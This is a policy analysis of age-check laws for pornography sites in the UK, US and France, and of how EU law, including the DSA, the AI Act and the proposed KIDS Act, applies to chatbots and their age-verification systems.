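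Ofcom changed its methods between the two rounds and warns against comparing their overall results, so this study can't show whether 8% is higher or lower than before the law. On iPhones and iPads, switching on a personal VPN also turns off the tracking software, so a child who used one to reach Pornhub would have disappeared from the data. The sample stops at age 14, although older teenagers are the most likely to use VPNs.

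Surveys fill some of these gaps. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the British government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. It found that 39% had got round an age check at least once, but this figure covers every kind of online service and mostly concerns the weakest checks. The most common method was to enter a false date of birth.

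The figures for particular kinds of evasion are more useful:

- 37% had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check.
- 10% had got past a check by changing their apparent location.
- 7% used a VPN to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games.
- Roughly 3% had used a parent's or relative's ID. (BMG gives this as 11% of the 24% who had pretended to be someone old enough.)

If these answers carry over to pornography, British minors are more likely to move to an unchecked site than to use a VPN. Adults in the American panel did the reverse, with about 30 hours of viewing continued through VPNs and 10 moved to other sites. The difference may be partly because Pornhub's American users had no legitimate way to get in, and partly because a VPN often costs money. But 43% of the children who used a VPN said that a parent paid for it, and the most common reason for having one was privacy.

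Other surveys give lower figures for evasion. In Ofcom research reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, only 5% of children said they had bypassed age gates, although 16% thought they could. The gap between 5% and 39% probably comes mostly from different definitions of an age check. Children may also hide what they have done, especially when a parent has just handed them the questionnaire, as in most of BMG's interviews.

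None of this shows whether children see less pornography than before. Ofcom's tracker survey comes closest, because it asked children aged 11 to 17 about harmful content before and after the checks began. The share who recalled seeing some in the previous four weeks was essentially unchanged, at 70% in spring 2025 and 73% in late 2025. But the question covers bullying, violence and other material as well as pornography, and children often see such content on social media. The charity Internet Matters told Ofcom that its research among 9- to 17-year-olds found that exposure to pornography had increased. This is awkward for supporters of the checks, though the research does not separate porn sites from social media either.

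### Blocking and mirrors in France

Arcom can order a site blocked for up to two years and can order search engines to remove it from their results within 48 hours, according to Interface's *Mind the Gap* (2025).

A block of this kind applies to an address, and the operator can put the same site up at another one. How well blocking works therefore depends on how fast the regulator can extend it to copies. Suppose a mirror appears two days after each block and the regulator takes ten days to block it. Users who follow the site to each new address are then locked out for only two days in every twelve. If the regulator took one day, they would be locked out for two days in every three. The two-year maximum hardly affects these users, although it may greatly affect someone who knows only the original address.

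Removing a site from search results supports the block, because users still have to find the new address. The British findings suggest that this could also help against unchecked sites. A child whose search for pornography finds only sites that check ages has to work harder to see any.

Aylo's withdrawal from France left its customers with no official mirror to follow, so their main options are a VPN or a competitor. The American results are a reasonable guide to what they might do, except that the French order of 2025 covers XVideos and XNXX, which absorbed most of the displaced viewing in the United States. If those two sites comply, French users will have fewer familiar alternatives, which should mean more VPN use, more visits to obscure sites and more people giving up. If they do not comply, the pattern in France would be much like that in Texas.

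Strict rules can fail to protect children if they do not reach foreign sites. R Street Institute's *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways* cites a study which found that Germany's law did little to keep children off porn sites based abroad.

### How a large fall in traffic can hide a small fall in exposure

An example with invented numbers shows why the traffic figures can mislead. Suppose minors make 100 visits to porn sites in a month, 60 of them to sites that then introduce an age check. The check lets 12 of the 60 through, perhaps with a parent's ID, and stops the other 48. Of those 48, 12 are made through a VPN instead, 24 go to unchecked sites and 12 no longer happen.

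| Minors' visits | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Checked sites, without a VPN | 60 | 12 |
| Checked sites, through a VPN | 0 | 12 |
| Unchecked sites | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 88 |

A regulator who measures domestic traffic from minors to the checked sites sees a fall of 80%, while minors' total exposure has fallen by 12%. A press release could accurately cite either figure.

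The fall in exposure equals the share of visits that went to sites with a check (60%), times the share of those visits that the check stops (80%), times the share of stopped visits where the visitor gives up (25%).

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.12

In this example, extending the check to more sites achieves more than perfecting it on the large ones. A perfect check, which stopped all 60 visits, would raise the reduction only from 12% to 15% if minors gave up as readily as before. Extending the existing check to sites that account for 80% of visits would raise it to 16% on the same assumption. But with fewer unchecked sites left, more minors would probably give up. If half of those stopped did, the reduction would be 32%.

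The American results break down the same way. About 51% of viewing time was on sites that complied, and about 21% of that time stopped, so total viewing time fell by nearly 11%. Brown and colleagues point out that checking age on the device, as Aylo proposes, could reduce VPN use but would not stop people moving to sites that ignore the rules. In the example above, it would address the 12 visits made through a VPN but not the 24 that moved to those sites.

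Counting visits can also hide a benefit, because a few heavy users make most of the visits. Suppose that the 100 visits come from 30 children, with 20 visiting once and ten visiting eight times each. If the 12 visits that stop are all by children who would have visited once, the number of children exposed falls by 40%, from 30 to 18, while visits fall by only 12%. Real use was uneven in Ofcom's study, where a tenth of the children who visited porn sites accounted for 78% of the time spent on them, even after Ofcom excluded one child who spent more time there than all the others combined.

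### Does evasion defeat the policy?

Techdirt argues that age-check laws fail to protect children and push users from regulated sites to unregulated ones. The British evidence supports part of this, since some children look for unchecked sites and find them easily. Tech Policy Press warns that some minors may see more extreme material on sites that ignore the law than they would have seen otherwise.

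The data don't support the claim that the laws achieve nothing. Lang and colleagues thought a net reduction likely, and Brown and colleagues measured one among adults, who were not the target. The traffic figures that Techdirt relies on cover everyone, so they cannot show that children in particular have moved to unchecked sites. When an adult goes to an unchecked site to avoid a face scan, that is a drawback of the law but not a failure to protect a child.

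Supporters can reply that a check is worth having even if a determined 16-year-old can get around it. Shops refuse to sell alcohol to children even though older friends sometimes buy it for them. A small obstacle may be enough to stop a 9-year-old who follows a link out of curiosity, or someone who lands on a porn site by mistake. Younger children are also less likely to have used a VPN. In BMG's survey, 17% of those aged 11 and 12 had ever used one, compared with 31% of those aged 16 and 17.

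This is plausible, but the case that age checks protect accidental viewers is weaker than it sounds. Among children in BMG's survey who had recently seen explicit sexual content, 40% had come across it while scrolling and 25% had been looking for it. Scrolling mostly means a social media feed, where an age check on Pornhub makes no difference. Children do reach porn sites by accident, for example through pop-ups, but Ofcom takes their use of search engines as a sign of intent.

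The checks have most likely reduced minors' total exposure modestly so far, mainly among younger children and those who were not trying very hard to see pornography. Among older teenagers who want to see it, the checks have probably changed where they watch more than whether they do. The British record therefore only partly meets the last requirement of premise 1, that fewer minors see pornography, and even this is quite uncertain. The American laws have done less, because two of the three largest sites ignored them.

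A study that could settle the matter would follow the same minors, including those aged 15 to 17, from before a check begins until at least a year after. It would need a comparison group in a country without the check, and tracking software that keeps working when a child turns on a VPN, as Comscore's does for adults. It should record whether pornography appeared on the screen, and report the number of children exposed separately from the time they spent. Where regulators block sites, it should also record how soon mirror sites appear and how many children find them.

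If the share of 8- to 12-year-olds who see pornography fell and stayed down while older teenagers carried on as before, the case for friction would be strong. If exposure at every age returned to its old level within a few months, Techdirt would be largely right. If total exposure fell but the remaining viewing moved to more extreme sites, people would have to decide how much extra harm to some children they would accept to spare others.

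Ofcom plans another round of its tracking study later in 2026. That round can show whether children are moving to unchecked sites, but it cannot provide a proper baseline from before July 2025. The EU can still collect one if researchers start before the four large sites replace their one-click checks.

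## Which chatbots the EU duties cover, now and under the proposed KIDS Act

The Commission's cases against the adult sites rely on Article 28(1), which applies to online platforms, and on Articles 34 and 35, which apply to the largest services. Premise 2 is that chatbot providers have duties of the same kind. That depends on whether chatbots fit the same legal categories, and most do not fit them well.

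The main obstacle is that a service counts as an online platform only if it disseminates its users' information to the public. When a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about a bad day at school, the company may store the message, but the public does not see it, and the reply comes from the company's own model rather than another user.

*Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, September 2025) described standalone chatbots as being in a "regulatory grey zone" under both the DSA and the British Online Safety Act. The European Commission's guidelines on minors, published in summer 2025, mention chatbots and companions as features that companies increasingly build into online platforms, but do not explain what happens when the chatbot is the whole service.

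### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). That is about three and a half times the threshold for designation, and a third more than the 120.4 million it reported in October 2025.

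The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users enter a query on any subject, searches in principle all websites, and returns results "in any format" in which users can find related information. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that a written answer is such a format, so a chatbot that reads web pages and summarises them qualifies just as a list of links does. The European Commission reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, which calls it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts of all kinds and can also search the web.

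The legal argument is less secure on whether ChatGPT is an intermediary service, which a search engine must also be under the DSA. EU lawmakers wrote that category for companies that transmit or store other people's information. The Verfassungsblog essay argues that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores feedback from its users, which the essay treats as hosting. That seems a stretch, since people are not searching for that feedback. But Google does not build its index from information its users supply either, and the Commission designated Google Search years ago. No court had ruled on how the definition applies to generative AI when the essay appeared.

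ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* notes. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission has treated ChatGPT as an ordinary search engine under the DSA since 2024, as has OpenAI in its transparency reports, though some news reports called it the first chatbot to fall under the DSA.

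The heavier duties begin in January 2027. The Commission will supervise them with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI has its EU establishment in Ireland. If the first audit follows about a year later, as it seems to for other designated services, OpenAI will receive it around January 2028 and have three months to publish it with its risk assessment. Parents may not be able to read how OpenAI rates the risks to their children until spring 2028.

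### Does the designation reach ordinary conversations?

The 159.1 million figure covers only people who use ChatGPT to search. Romantic role-play and long conversations about self-harm don't require a web search. If the designation covers only the search function, it misses much of what worries people about minors and chatbots.

The Commission has left itself room to go further by claiming, in its announcement, the power to examine the functionalities behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". Article 34 similarly requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is itself a related system. Even if it isn't, they argue, OpenAI must assess how it designs and uses the model behind the search answers, from training data to the ranking of sources, and this would give regulators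 a view of ChatGPT as a whole.

They add that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. The comparison may help OpenAI more than the Commission, because if Snapchat's private messages stayed outside the designation, ChatGPT's private conversations could too. The EU's General Court made a similar division in September 2025, when it treated the online shop Zalando as an online platform for the goods that other sellers offer there, but not for the goods it sells itself. If a court divided ChatGPT in the same way, the designation would cover its searches but not its other functions.

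The Commission's best argument is probably that OpenAI can hardly assess the risk of ChatGPT's web-based answers while ignoring its other answers, because ChatGPT can start searching partway through a conversation. A teenager who asks about self-harm may get one reply that is based on web pages and another that isn't. The argument works less well for a role-play that never uses web search. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, OpenAI can defend a narrow risk assessment.

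### Which of the adult sites' duties carry over

| Duty | Pornhub | ChatGPT from January 2027 | Companion app without designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | Yes | No | Only if it is an online platform and not a small company |
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reduce those risks, Article 35 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay for a yearly audit, Article 37 | Yes | Yes | No |

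Article 28 covers online platforms, so it does not apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine. In its announcement, the Commission distinguished between the two categories. Reddit and Roblox, designated the same day, count as platforms because they let users disseminate content to the public, whereas ChatGPT already had the general duties of a search engine. OpenAI has also let users publish customised versions of ChatGPT for others to use, which looks much more like dissemination to the public, but the Commission did not rely on this in its announcement.

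The rule that the guidelines on minors interpret therefore does not apply to OpenAI, and neither does the guidelines' call for age verification on high-risk platforms. The Commission can still press OpenAI for an age check under Article 35, so this gap matters less.

The Commission would have a harder case to prove against OpenAI than against the porn sites. For those sites, officials had to show that a child could get in with one click and that the sites' other measures didn't make up for it. OpenAI can argue that parental controls or safer answers for teenagers reduce the risk as much as an age check would. The Commission would then have to show that they don't, without guidelines written for the purpose.

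### Five hard cases

Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, defines an AI companion as any chatbot that people can use for companionship, whether it is part of a social network, a general assistant or a separate app. For a worried parent that is a sensible definition. The DSA divides the same services quite differently:

| Service | Most likely position under the DSA | Duty towards minors |
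|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without web search | Disputed | Risk assessment and mitigation, if the designation reaches it |
| Grok inside the social network X | Part of a very large online platform | Article 28, risk assessment and mitigation |
| Companion service where users publish characters | Online platform | Article 28, unless the company is small |
| One-to-one companion app | Hosting service at most | No specific duty |
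| Open-weight model on a home computer | No intermediary service | None |

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, replies publicly to users' posts on X, so X must account for it like any other feature of the platform. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been integrated into a social network, as Grok is. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case about X's use of Grok, partly over sexualised fake images. But Grok also has its own website and app, where conversations are private and not part of a social network. The rule on minors would clearly apply to a message Grok sent a child on X, but it might not apply to the same message sent on Grok's own website or app.

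On some companion services, such as Character.AI, users write a name, description and opening line for a character, then publish it for strangers to talk to. The service stores those texts and disseminates them to the public, which makes it an online platform under the DSA. The DSA exempts services where public dissemination is only a minor and ancillary feature, but a catalogue of user-made characters is often the main attraction. Article 28(1) requires a high level of safety for minors "on their service", and talking to the characters is what the service is for. The company could still argue that its duty covers only the catalogue because the conversations are private, but that argument is weak given this wording.

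With a one-to-one companion app such as Replika, each user shapes a single artificial friend that nobody else interacts with. The company may count as a hosting service because it stores the user's messages and pictures. Hosting services have some duties about illegal content, but none specific to minors. Because an app of this kind is not an online platform, it would not be a very large online platform even with 100 million European users.

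Changing an app's features can change which duties apply. A one-to-one companion app becomes a platform if it adds a public gallery of users' characters, and may become a search engine if it lets the companion search the web. A company could also avoid Article 28 by closing its gallery, but this would not help a child who is already attached to one character.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine. No company then stores or transmits the conversation, so no company has DSA duties for it. The website that offered the download may well be an online platform, but its duties concern the files it distributes, and it cannot see what the model later writes.

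The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, wants legislators to remove these oddities in the EU's 2027 review of the DSA by adding "online chatbots" as a category alongside platforms and search engines (CCDH, 2026). In the meantime, it wants the Commission to designate large standalone chatbots as very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Of the two proposals, only the new category would solve the problem of Replika, because a companion that never searches the web does not meet the definition of a search engine.

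The EU duties currently cover chatbots inside large social networks and partly cover ChatGPT, but they don't cover one-to-one companion chatbots. This gap matters because companies design those companions to form attachments with users.

### What the AI Act and data protection law add

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they disseminate anything. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, as 5Rights' *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* explains. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might cover a companion chatbot that begs a lonely 13-year-old not to log off, but an authority would have to show both the effect on the child's behaviour and the actual or likely harm.

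*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, reviews the law and tests Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It finds EU law promising on paper but limited in practice, partly because it is unclear which companion features count as manipulation. *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act* finds a similar gap in how the AI Act ranks risks. Chatbots made for entertainment can fall into the Act's limited-risk class, where the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which a teenager who has spent months with a companion usually knows already.

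The AI Act does not generally require chatbots to check users' ages. Data protection law does not either, but a regulator has used it to demand an age check from a companion app.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block those who said they were underage. The Garante also objected to replies unsuitable for children. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing the data and any age check, although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka had introduced an age check since the order, but the Garante considered it still deficient.

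The Italian case against Luka is the closest thing in Europe to an adult-site case against a chatbot. Luka had no establishment in the EU, so the Italian authority could act without going through a home country, a step that complicated the French cases. Its order also took effect long before any fine. But two years later the authority was still dissatisfied with the age check, which is much the same problem as with porn sites that install weak ones.

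Data protection law is also an indirect way of protecting children from content. It governs whether a company may process a child's data. Where the company relies on consent, children can give it themselves from age 16, or from a lower age if their country sets one, with a minimum of 13. In Italy the age is 14. A company that handles a 15-year-old's data lawfully has met most of its duties under this law, even if its chatbot gives dangerous advice about self-harm.

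### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces"), which would cover chatbots directly. The Act is best known for its rules on social media. Children under 13 could not have accounts, those aged 13 and 14 could have only a limited account run through a parent's, and from 15 they could open their own.

Press accounts describe no such ladder of ages for chatbots, although the idea had support in the European Parliament. In 2025 its consumer protection committee backed a minimum age of 16, without parental consent, for both social media and AI companions, by 32 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The Commission instead proposed rules on how companies design chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants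 to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, gives the most detailed account of these, which are in Article 14:

- Providers must avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not reuse what it learned from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- Providers must assess the risks before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards. Micro and small companies are exempt from the monitoring only.
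- Social networks, video-sharing platforms and games may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy.

The proposed KIDS Act's duties would apply to AI companions and to "general conversational chatbots" if minors can access them, whether or not they disseminate information to the public or search the web. They would cover Replika, as well as ChatGPT when it writes a story. Small companies, which are exempt from Article 28, would have most of the new duties. Of the five hard cases, only the model on a home computer would probably fall outside them, because nobody provides it as a service.

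### Would chatbots be off by default?

Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) states that companions and chatbots would be disabled by default for minors under the proposed KIDS Act. Stanciuc's *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (2026) reports the same of AI companions. Roeingh describes a narrower ban, on automatically activating chatbots that are embedded in another service.

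The narrower version, which would exclude standalone chatbots, makes more sense. Instagram can leave its chatbot off until a teenager turns it on. Switching off a standalone chatbot would disable the whole product, and a 14-year-old who installs ChatGPT has already chosen to use it. If the rule did cover standalone chatbots, somebody would have to turn them on, presumably a parent, and the default would start to work like a parental consent rule. That would make a large difference for a product that most teenagers use for homework, so Parliament and the Council should state clearly whether the rule covers standalone chatbots.

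### Dependency and memory

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Compliance with such a rule is hard to test. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but weeks of them might be, and a provider would have to predict that harm before launch.

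Some of this behaviour also comes from training, which tends to make models agreeable and empathetic in general, rather than from features that someone added. Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly address training. A provider could remove the companion's name, face and declarations of friendship and still have a chatbot that feels like a friend. The rule also treats a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old alike as minors, although the same design may affect them quite differently.

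The limit on memory is much easier to test. An auditor can use a test account to mention a fear on Monday and check whether the chatbot brings it up on Tuesday. But if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts the evening before, the limit may cause the chatbot to misread a related remark the next day. The safety exception covers this case, but it requires the provider to store the most sensitive part of the conversation and retrieve it later.

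The memory rule also makes age checks hard to avoid. A company that does not know which users are minors must either switch memory off by default for everyone or check users' ages. Adults like a chatbot that remembers them, so most companies will probably want to check. The proposal also directly requires services and app stores to provide age assurance, and it accepts the Commission's app as one way to do so. A check in the app store would not cover someone who opens the chatbot in a browser.

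Article 14, as reported, is mostly about relationships. The risk assessment that providers make before launch would cover sexual content and self-harm, unless other articles set stricter rules for them. For these harms, the KIDS Act may therefore change less than headlines about "AI friends" suggest, at least for ChatGPT, which will already have to assess risks to minors under the DSA.

### The reversed burden of proof

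The KIDS Act would require the largest companies to show that their services are safe for children, whereas under the DSA the Commission has to show that a company broke the law. The companies would submit compliance plans for independent audit before introducing a relevant service or feature, and the Commission could order corrections based on the auditor's report. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that investigations would have to end within 90 days and that fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, the same ceiling as in the DSA.

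Under a 90-day limit, the porn-site case that the Commission opened on 27 May 2025 would have ended by 25 August. But officials would still need to gather the same evidence, and they could investigate informally for a year before opening a case. Reversing the burden of proof would help more, because a company that only asked users to confirm their age with a click would have to explain why that was enough.

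The audits are a weaker part of the plan, given that Stripchat's DSA audit was fully positive. An audit before launch fixes one fault of the yearly cycle, because it happens before children use the product. But chatbot companies release new models several times a year, so the rule's value depends on which releases count as a new service or feature.

LaCasse and Xinhua both report that the proposed KIDS Act would make very large online platforms prove in advance that they have followed its design rules. ChatGPT is a very large online search engine, and no one-to-one companion can be designated as a platform. Taken literally, the reports mean that the strictest part of the Act would apply to chatbots built into X or Snapchat but not to ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot in Europe. The reports may be using "platform" loosely, and legislators could close any gap with a few words. If they don't,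 OpenAI will have to follow the design rules but won't have to prove in advance that it has done so.

### Who would enforce it, and when

Enforcement of the KIDS Act would build on the existing systems for enforcing the DSA and the AI Act, according to Xinhua. This suggests that the Commission would oversee the services it has designated under the DSA. The AI Act leaves most other systems to national authorities, but gives the Commission's AI Office a role where the same company develops both the model and the chatbot. If the KIDS Act keeps that division, OpenAI would answer mainly to the Commission, and the maker of a small companion app that uses another company's model would answer to a national authority. Responsibility for porn sites is divided in much the same way, and the national authorities' coordinated action on those sites has produced no visible cases.

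The Commission has sent the proposal to the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Both must agree before it can become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). As of early December 2026, neither appears to have settled its position. The DSA took 22 months from proposal to adoption and another 16 before it applied in full. At that pace, the KIDS Act would pass in the summer of 2028 and apply from late 2029. A child who is 13 today may well be an adult before an authority decides the first case, though political pressure could speed up the process.

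### Supporters and critics

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, supports putting companion and general chatbots under one set of rules. Its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) argues that existing EU law does not adequately deal with emotional dependency or with harmful responses "in moments of crisis". The institute also wants lawmakers to define the protections clearly and have them independently verified. The single framework is a strength because, as Roeingh notes, the boundary between a companion and a general chatbot is hard to predict. If both carry the same duties, a company cannot reduce its own by calling its companion an assistant.

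Most of the criticism concerns age checks and comes from an unusually wide range of groups. Meineck (2026), in *So breit ist die Kritik an Alterskontrollen im EU Kids Act*, reports that the German child protection association, parents' groups and the hackers of the Chaos Computer Club have all warned against them. Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, argues on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that age gates would undermine the privacy of all users, including adults. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, fears that records linking children to their parents would attract criminals. It has an interest in lighter rules, but the European Consumer Organisation, which usually opposes it, also told reporters that age verification is no "silver bullet".

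Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, considers the planned age checks unnecessary and the technology immature (Meineck, 2026, *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*). His view is harder for the Commission to dismiss because his job includes advising the EU institutions on privacy.

*Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act* (Meineck, 2026) summarises a 36-page critique by the researcher Michael Veale, who warns that the Act could force even harmless services to check ages and could endanger children in difficult families. Both points apply to chatbots. Most conversations with a general chatbot are harmless, yet the provider would have to establish the age of everyone who wants the full version. If parents control the switch, a teenager who wants to ask about violence at home may need permission from the person committing it.

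These objections apply much more strongly to an age check at the entrance than to the design rules. A provider could limit memory and remove simulated affection for every user without asking anyone's age. Few companies will want to do this, because adults pay for those features.

### The UK, Australia and the United States

Other countries regulate chatbots differently. The UK's Online Safety Act covers those that let users share content, search the web or produce pornography, which leaves a gap for one-to-one companions much like the DSA's. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Australia has gone furthest on age checks. Industry codes that took effect there in March 2026 require companion chatbots capable of sexual or self-harm content to keep it from minors, and to use age assurance where the risk is high.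 The United States has no federal law of this kind, but several bills have been proposed. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, that act would require a family account for children under 13 and parental consent for teenagers, and a separate Senate bill to restrict chatbots for children left committee by 22 votes to 0. The CHATBOT Act's rule for under-13s applies only if the provider knows the user's age, which could give companies a reason not to find out. California has had a law on companion chatbots since January 2026, with extra protections for users the company knows to be minors. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by state legislators by August, and argues that many of them wrongly copy age verification and bans from social media.

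## How chatbot providers establish a user's age, and how minors get past it

A visitor to an adult site usually has no account and leaves within minutes, but many chatbot users log in, and the company may hold months of their conversations. This is relevant to premise 3, that the same checks would work on a chatbot, because a company can use a long history to infer a user's age from what they write. It is also relevant to premise 4, that users would evade the checks in the same ways, because an age status tied to an account still applies when the user is in another country.

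### What the main providers do

Most chatbots' terms set a minimum age of 13, and many providers rely mainly on the age that users declare at sign-up, according to Olunrewaju. The best-known companies have added various measures to this, and they change them often:

- OpenAI admits users to ChatGPT from the age of 13 and gives those under 18 a restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens. It uses age inference to find minors who have claimed to be adults.
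- Google lets parents open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 through Family Link, its system of parent-managed accounts. In 2025 it began to infer the ages of American account holders from signals such as their searches and the YouTube videos they watch. Adults whom it misjudges can send an ID or a selfie.
- Meta announced in January 2026 that it would stop teenagers from using the AI characters in its apps, though not its general assistant. The restriction also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom its software took for teenagers.
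- Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18, which they confirm at sign-up. In December 2025 it described software that flags people who mention in conversation that they are younger, so that it can close their accounts.
- Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for under-18s in November 2025. It uses its own inference model, backed by an outside verification company.
- xAI's terms for Grok set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission below 18. Neither condition stops a child who ignores it.

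Anthropic's written rule is the strictest, but its barrier at sign-up is the same one the porn sites had. The rule also makes mistakes more serious. A company with a teen version can move a suspected minor into it on fairly weak evidence, because an adult moved by mistake can keep using the chatbot. A company without one has to close the account, so it needs stronger evidence before it acts.

### OpenAI's system step by step

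OpenAI has published the most about its method. It set out its first plans in OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), where it ranked teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom when the three conflict. The rollout began in January 2026, and ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company updated in November 2026, gives most of the details:

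1. The user states a date of birth. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).
2. For everyone else, a model looks for signs of a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The help page adds the general topics that the user talks about.
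3. If the model is unsure, OpenAI applies the teen version.
4. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. ChatGPT now limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also stops showing ads.
5. An adult can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images.
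6. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops inferring that user's age.

The last step is a weak point because OpenAI asks for proof of age only once per account, whereas the Commission wants adult sites to check at every visit. If a 15-year-old persuades an older brother to take the selfie, ChatGPT will treat the account as an adult's from then on, even if later chats about ninth-grade homework suggest otherwise. OpenAI could catch some of these cases by continuing to run its age-prediction model on verified accounts. But it exempts those accounts, and presents this as a privacy benefit for people who do not want the company to draw conclusions from their conversations. Those people can also object by email, but the only sure way to avoid the predictions is to show Persona their face or a document.

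In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. According to its help page, however, only users whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time. Others have to check whether the option is available to them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults ended up in the teen version and resented having to give up privacy to leave it. These anecdotes don't show how common the mistake is.

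Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* points out that the appeal relies on conventional selfie biometrics. Adults mistaken for minors therefore have to go through the face scan that an adult site would have requested at the start. The scan will probably misjudge many of them too, because the adults the model is most likely to mistake for minors are students who ask for essay help late in the evening, and facial analysis software struggles with the same age group.

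Parents can link their ChatGPT account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over through an email invitation. They can then set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT or turn off its memory of past conversations, but they cannot read the teenager's conversations. The link covers only that account, so the teenager can avoid the controls by opening another with a different email address.

### Whether the system runs in the EU

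OpenAI originally held back age inference in the EU, citing regional requirements, and promised it "in the coming weeks". In May, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) said it would launch "soon". Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* noted that the company's help page still said "in the coming weeks" on 18 August 2026, seven months after the original promise.

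By November OpenAI had removed the sentence about the EU from the page, but had not added a statement that the rollout was complete. The page includes special instructions for Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document. This shows that OpenAI uses age verification in one EU country. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI uses age inference there, because Italy's privacy regulator has pressed the company over age checks since 2023 and the Italian procedure may have a separate origin.

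At least until August, the only age check on an EU teenager who gave a false date of birth was self-declaration, which the Commission rejects on porn sites. The delay is most likely due to data protection law, since inference depends on analysing how people use the service. The other companies' minimum ages also apply in the EU, but it is less clear how far their inference systems reach, and Google's began in the United States.

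### The shelved adult version

OpenAI's plans for erotic content would have made ChatGPT much more like the sites in the Commission's case. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with the chatbot, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". The feature was to cover text only, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

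All eight members of OpenAI's council on well-being and AI warned against it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would almost certainly get access.

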